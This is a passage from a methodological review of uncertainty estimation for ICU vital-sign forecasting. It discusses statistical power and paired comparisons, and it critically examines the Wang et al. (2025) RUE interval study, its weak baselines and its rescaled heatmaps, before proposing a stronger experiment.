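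Pairing matters because some patients are hard to forecast with any method. Suppose 11 test patients have an average CRPS for heart rate of 3.00 beats per minute with the sparse GP and 2.78 with a new method. The standard deviations across patients are 1.8 and 1.7. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the improvement of −1.3 to 1.8, which includes zero. If the new method improves most patients' scores by similar amounts, so that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.24, the paired interval is 0.06 to 0.38.

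With so few patients, resampling gives intervals that are about a sixth too narrow, so the paired interval above uses the Student-t distribution. Based on the same figures, a true improvement would have to be a little over 0.2 beats, about 7% of the GP's score, for an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time. If a new method's expected gain is smaller than that, a researcher should find more test patients before running the comparison. On MIMIC, rotating the test group through all 57 recordings would help, although the resulting models share training data, so their scores are not fully independent.

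Eighteen outcomes (six signals at three horizons) and several rival methods give well over a hundred comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. The safest plan is to choose one primary comparison beforehand, such as CRPS against the sparse GP, averaged over all signals and horizons, and to treat the rest as descriptive.

Results for patient groups are noisier than overall results. In the foundation-model study, estimation noise alone made the estimated quantile-conditioned error exceed the horizon-wise error by 0.043 on datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, and by about 0.01 on large ones. A small group can therefore look badly calibrated even when the model is perfect. Each group's result should include the number of patients and an interval computed by resampling those patients.

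The groups must also depend only on what was known when the model made the forecast, such as the last recorded pressure, the variability over the input window or whether the patient was receiving a drug to raise blood pressure. The hours in which pressure fell to 90 mmHg or less matter most, but scoring only those hours penalizes good forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecast has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 10, pressure will fall to 90 or less in about 7% of such hours, and in those hours the forecast mean will be about 19 mmHg too high on average. A model that always forecasts 86 would score far better on the same hours, even though it would be useless on the ward.

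## A published intensive-care comparison, examined step by step

*Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (Wang et al., 2025) compares two new kinds of prediction interval with six existing ones on the MIMIC and PhysioNet 2012 data. Both new kinds are based on RUE, a score of how badly a decoder rebuilds the input window. They performed best overall, but the paper shows the interval results only as rescaled heatmaps, and some of the competing methods were run with weak settings. The study is fairly good evidence that RUE rises with forecast error, but much weaker evidence that RUE-based intervals are better than those of a well-built GP or BNN.

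### The design and the baseline settings

RUE, Monte Carlo dropout and noise injection used a feed-forward network as the forecaster, while the sparse GP, the BNN and the evidential network made their own forecasts. Every baseline's score then went through normalised conformal prediction at the 95% level.

| Baseline | Settings |
|---|---|
| RUE, summed over all inputs | Network and decoder sizes from a grid search |
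| SGPR | GPflow software, radial (squared exponential) kernel, 39 randomly chosen inducing points for MIMIC and 103 for PhysioNet 2012 |
| BNN | torchbnn software, Bayesian linear layers, prior mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, 10 samples |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20% dropout on the second-to-last layer, 10 samples |
| Noise injection (Infer-Noise) | Noise level between 0.00001 and 0.5, chosen to minimise absolute forecast error, 10 samples |
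| Evidential regression | TorchUncertainty software, penalty weight 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues describe the numbers of inducing points as 0.1% and 1% of the training cases. The first percentage is right, but 1% of PhysioNet's 11,608 cases is 116, not 103, so the 103 may come from an earlier version of the data.

Wang and colleagues made several good choices. Anyone can download both datasets and repeat the work. Testing at two sampling rates also mattered, because a different new method did best on each dataset. They ran every experiment five times, and their appendix reports each forecaster's accuracy separately from the quality of its uncertainty score.

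The shared conformal wrapper fixed a problem in the group's earlier work. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested RUE on the same 57 MIMIC recordings in *An Uncertainty Estimation Model for Health Signal Prediction*. Their dropout intervals were the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of ten runs, with no allowance for noise, and covered only 52 to 70% of readings. These intervals were bound to perform worse than RUE's, which were based on errors on validation patients.

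### The two new kinds of interval

Normalised conformal prediction needs a single score per window, so it uses the sum of RUE's reconstruction errors. Both new methods keep the errors separate, which gives 25 errors for a PhysioNet window of five signals over five hours.

The nearest-neighbour method finds the validation windows whose reconstruction errors are most similar to the new window's and sets the half-width of the interval from their absolute forecast errors. The number of neighbours is normally the square root of the number of validation windows, which gives 94 for MIMIC and 35 for PhysioNet. With 35 neighbours, the 95% interval would depend on the single largest error among them, so Wang and colleagues used 80 for PhysioNet. With 94 or 80 neighbours, the half-width is the fourth-largest error.

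The Gaussian copula method fits one formula to all the validation windows:

1. Replace each rebuilding error $\rho$ and each forecast error $e$ by its percentile among the validation windows, then convert the percentile to the matching point on a standard bell curve. Call the results $\rho^*$ and $e^*$.
2. Fit a joint Gaussian distribution to the $\rho^*$ and $e^*$ values.
3. For a new window, compute the distribution of $e^*$ given its $\rho^*$ values, and take the 95th percentile.
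4. Convert that value back to a percentile, and read off the forecast error at that percentile of the validation windows. This is the half-width.

Suppose heart rate errors have a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, so a constant 95% interval would be ±9.8. For simplicity, assume there is only one rebuilding error and that $\rho^*$ and $e^*$ have a correlation of 0.4. A window whose rebuilding error is at the 90th percentile has $\rho^*=1.28$. Its $e^*$ then has a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.92, so the 95th percentile is 2.02. That is the 97.8th percentile of the validation errors, which gives an interval of ±11.5. A window at the 10th percentile gets ±7.0.

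In both methods, the half-width cannot exceed the largest error in the validation group, even when a new patient is unlike everyone in that group and the uncertainty is greatest. Normalised conformal intervals have no such limit.

Neither method keeps the usual conformal guarantee, because the nearest-neighbour method chooses calibration windows that resemble the new one and the copula's coverage depends on the joint Gaussian assumption. MIMIC also has only about six validation recordings, so the 94 neighbours could all come from an hour and a half of steady readings from one person.

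### What the heatmaps show

On MIMIC, the nearest-neighbour and copula intervals had the lowest (best) scores on the combined criterion CWFDC. Their coverage was closer to 95% than that of the intervals from summed RUE with normalised conformal prediction, but they were slightly wider.

On PhysioNet 2012, the copula intervals had the best CWFDC and were the narrowest. Summed RUE with normalised conformal prediction was close behind, so on the hourly data most of the benefit may come from RUE itself rather than the copula. The nearest-neighbour intervals did worse. Wang and colleagues show one PhysioNet patient whose systolic pressure fell outside the summed-RUE interval but stayed inside the other two. This one case is weak evidence, because even a correct 95% interval misses one reading in 20.

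They suggest using the copula when the errors are closer to Gaussian, as measured by the Henze–Zirkler statistic, which was 1.5 for PhysioNet and 2.4 for MIMIC. But for non-Gaussian data this statistic grows with the number of cases, and MIMIC has seven times as many validation windows, so if they computed it on those windows, the difference may reflect sample size. Their better evidence is within MIMIC, where the copula did worst at two minutes ahead, the horizon with the highest statistic (3.3).

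### What the heatmaps hide

Before drawing the heatmaps, Wang and colleagues rescaled each measure within each horizon so that the best method scores 0 and the worst scores 1. CWFDC values of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 would have the same colours as 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. The heatmaps show the methods' order and relative spacing, but not whether the best method is better by 1% or by a factor of ten.

Wang and colleagues' raw 2023 figures show how misleading this can be. The table covers forecasts one minute ahead by models trained on ten MIMIC recordings. The last two columns apply the 2025 criterion and rescaling to the 2023 figures. Width is a share of the signal's range. The two RUE methods are earlier versions of the new intervals.

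| Method | Squared error | Coverage | Width | CWFDC | Rescaled CWFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUE, nearest neighbours | 0.099 | 85.5% | 0.07 | 9.31 | 0.08 |
| RUE, joint Gaussian | 0.099 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.100 | 63.7% | 0.04 | 98.66 | 1.00 |
| Exact GP | 0.491 | 98.5% | 0.38 | 1.61 | 0.00 |

The exact GP ranks first, although its squared error is five times the network's and its intervals span more than a third of the signal's range. Dropout's failure stretches the scale so much that the other three methods look nearly identical after rescaling. In the 2025 study, conformal prediction should have brought every method's coverage closer to 95%, so this distortion is probably smaller there.

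Even then, coverage would determine most rankings, because the penalty for falling from 95% to 94% exceeds the width of the nearest-neighbour intervals in the table.

The coverage heatmap also does not distinguish intervals that cover too many readings from those that cover too few. Wang and colleagues describe the nearest-neighbour intervals on PhysioNet as having poorer coverage, and elsewhere as wider. Both descriptions would be true if the intervals covered well over 95% of readings, which is much less dangerous than covering too few.

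It is also unclear whether the best coverage on MIMIC was close to 95%. With the full training set, the 2023 nearest-neighbour intervals covered 89 to 90% of readings. The 2025 version uses a slightly higher percentile of the neighbours' errors, which by itself would raise coverage by only about two percentage points.

### Forecast accuracy and uncertainty scores

The appendix gives unscaled numbers for the forecasts and the uncertainty scores. The squared errors in the table are averages over all horizons, and the other columns are for forecasts one step ahead. The correlation is between the uncertainty score and the absolute forecast error. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average error of a model's most certain forecasts, averaged over every share of forecasts kept, from a few to all of them. A lower AURC is better.

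| Method | MIMIC squared error | Correlation | AURC | PhysioNet squared error | Correlation | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUE | 0.1008 | 0.43 | 0.095 | 0.0024 | 0.28 | 0.025 |
| SGPR | 0.0962 | 0.21 | 0.084 | 0.0023 | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| BNN | 0.1028 | 0.29 | 0.116 | 0.0053 | 0.12 | 0.050 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.1017 | 0.19 | 0.125 | 0.0024 | 0.19 | 0.026 |
| Noise injection | 0.1008 | 0.09 | 0.128 | 0.0024 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
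| Evidential regression | 0.1010 | 0.24 | 0.074 | 0.0026 | 0.24 | 0.025 |

RUE had the highest correlation with error at all three horizons on both datasets. At the longest horizon, the noise-injection score was almost unrelated to error, so it shows roughly how a useless score would perform on the same network. RUE's AURC was 22% lower than that reference on MIMIC and 9% lower on PhysioNet.

The sparse GP had the lowest forecast error on both datasets and the lowest AURC in four of the six combinations of dataset and horizon. The AURC is an average of forecast errors, so it depends on the forecasting model, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that it is invariant to changes in that model. The BNN's AURC on PhysioNet is twice that of the other models mainly because its forecasts are worse. Part of the GP's lead also comes from more accurate forecasts.

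RUE also did best on the *σ-risk score*, the average error of forecasts whose rescaled uncertainty falls below a cut-off. It had the lowest error in five of the six combinations at the stricter cut-off, 0.1. However, the paper does not give the share of forecasts below the cut-off, which depends on how each method's uncertainty scores are distributed. If, for example, 10% of RUE's forecasts qualified and 40% of the GP's, RUE's average would cover a smaller and probably easier group.

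Wang and colleagues infer from RUE's high correlations that unfamiliar inputs are the main source of uncertainty in both datasets. A simpler explanation is that jumpy readings, such as an unstable heart rate, make a window hard for the decoder to rebuild and the patient's next readings hard to forecast. RUE could then track error well even if every window were familiar. They did not test the standard deviation of the last few readings, a simple alternative score that needs no decoder.

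### How strong the baselines were

**The sparse GP** forecast well, but its uncertainty estimates may have been less accurate because it had so few inducing points. If the 40 or so MIMIC training recordings were equally long, choosing 39 windows at random as inducing points would leave about 15 recordings with none. Training may have moved the points afterwards, but the paper does not report whether it did. Too few inducing points would make the intervals nearly equal in width.

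The results partly fit this explanation. The GP ordered forecasts well by difficulty, as its AURC shows, but its score's correlation with error on MIMIC was less than half of RUE's. A score can rank forecasts correctly and still be far from proportional to their errors, and normalised conformal prediction needs proportionality. The GP's variance also cannot exceed its prior variance, so it may understate uncertainty in the most extreme windows however many inducing points it has. Only a run with more inducing points would show which explanation is right.

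The GP may have had another weakness. If Wang and colleagues trained one GPflow model on all 18 MIMIC outputs together, the outputs would share one kernel and one noise variance, so every signal would get the same uncertainty at every horizon. In the group's 2023 study, the GP performed even worse. Wang and colleagues used scikit-learn's default kernel, which has a fixed length-scale of 1 and no fitted noise. If they left those defaults unchanged, they learned no hyperparameters from the data, which would explain the squared error of 0.491.

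**The BNN** was usable on MIMIC, where its error was 2% above the shared network's and its uncertainty score had the second-highest correlation with error. On PhysioNet its squared error was 2.2 times the shared network's, so its typical error was about 50% larger. Because of these larger errors, its intervals had to be wide after conformal calibration, however good its uncertainty estimates were.

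On PhysioNet, the BNN was probably forecasting something close to the overall average for most patients. Its AURC stayed at 0.050 to 0.051 between one and three hours ahead, while the other methods' AURC rose by about a fifth to a third. Forecasts based on recent readings should get worse at longer horizons. The scaling of the data may be the cause of the BNN's problem. PhysioNet values ran from 0 to 1, which made the squared error about 40 times smaller than on MIMIC. If the training loss was squared error plus a KL term with a similar weight on both datasets, the KL term would have counted about 40 times more relative to the squared error on PhysioNet and pulled the network's weights towards the prior.

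The comparison tuned **noise injection** in a way that was likely to make it perform poorly. Random noise inside a trained network rarely makes its forecasts more accurate, so a search for the lowest forecast error tends to pick the smallest noise level available. On both datasets, the network's squared error with noise injection matched the plain network's to four decimal places, which is what we would expect if the chosen noise was close to zero.

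Evidential regression was a reasonable baseline and had the lowest AURC on MIMIC for forecasts one minute ahead. Dropout was also reasonable once the conformal wrapper had corrected its scale.

Wang and colleagues did not test a deep ensemble, quantile regression or a forecast that repeats the last observed value. The last-value forecast is the most serious omission on MIMIC, where forecasts reach only three minutes ahead. The group's 2026 papers on RUE (Wang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) do not fill these gaps because they are about classification, not forecasting.

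### What cannot be determined

The paper leaves several details to a code repository, and its text and appendices settle only some of the questions that affect the comparison.

| Question | Answer from the paper |
|---|---|
| Are patients kept apart across the splits? | On PhysioNet, yes for training and validation, and the test cases come from a separate set. On MIMIC, possibly not, because Wang and colleagues label one "patient" 465n, which is the name of a recording. |
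| Do the GP and BNN intervals centre on their own forecasts? | Almost certainly, because the appendix lists a separate forecast error for each, but the paper does not state it. |
| Do the GP and BNN scores include the noise variance? | Cannot be determined. |
| Does the BNN have a noise output, and what is its KL weight? | Cannot be determined. |
| Which evidential variance serves as the score? | Cannot be determined. Wang and colleagues link the method to noise uncertainty, which suggests the noise variance. |
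| Did training move the GP's inducing points, and did each input have its own length-scale? | Cannot be determined. |
| How many runs were there? | Five, with means and standard deviations. The single set of case counts suggests that all five used the same patients. |
| What were the actual coverage and width of the intervals? | Cannot be determined, because only the rescaled heatmaps show them. |

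The variance question affects the GP's intervals most. The number of runs matters less than it seems. The GP's squared error varied by less than 0.0005 between runs, but that variation reflects only randomness in training, not the choice of test recordings.

### A stronger version of the experiment

Most of the weaknesses take little work to fix. The table keeps the two datasets and the conformal wrapper, and adds the methods and checks recommended in earlier sections.

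| Method | How to build it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Last observed value | Separate interval width for each signal and horizon | Whether any model is needed at these horizons |
| Variability of the window | Shared network's forecast, with the standard deviation of the recent readings as the score | Whether RUE does more than detect jumpy windows |
| Exact GP, on PhysioNet | One length-scale per input and a separate model for each output | How well a GP does without approximation |
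| SGPR, on MIMIC | 39, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 inducing points, chosen by greedy variance, with both bounds on the marginal likelihood at each size | Whether 39 points were enough |
| BNN | Outputs for mean and noise, standardised data, prior width and KL weight tuned on separate patients, 100 samples | Whether the PhysioNet failure came from the settings |
| Deep ensemble | Five networks with noise outputs, with the first also scored alone | Whether RUE improves on simply training the network again |
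| Quantile regression | Same network, with outputs at 2.5% and 97.5% | Whether intervals learned directly do as well |
| RUE, three versions | Summed score, copula and nearest neighbours, with all settings chosen on tuning patients | How much the separate rebuilding errors add |
| One foundation model, such as Chronos-2 | No training, run once on the same window and once on the patient's whole record so far | Whether a pretrained model makes the others unnecessary |

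The results should cover both raw and conformally wrapped intervals, in each signal's own units. The GP and BNN rows should appear twice, once with the noise variance in the conformal score and once without it.

The exact GP allows a further check on PhysioNet with Papadopoulos's full conformal method for GPs. The method requires exchangeable cases, which a researcher could obtain by drawing one window at random from each training patient. The GPyConform software implements the method, and its *References* list a 2026 paper by Papadopoulos that describes it.

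The main comparison should be on PhysioNet 2012. Its test cases come from roughly 1,200 patients, and MIMIC's come from about 11 recordings, so chance differences between methods should be about ten times smaller on PhysioNet. MIMIC can still show whether the ranking of methods changes with minute-by-minute data. Two datasets are still a small sample, because Dewolf and colleagues found that results vary considerably between datasets.
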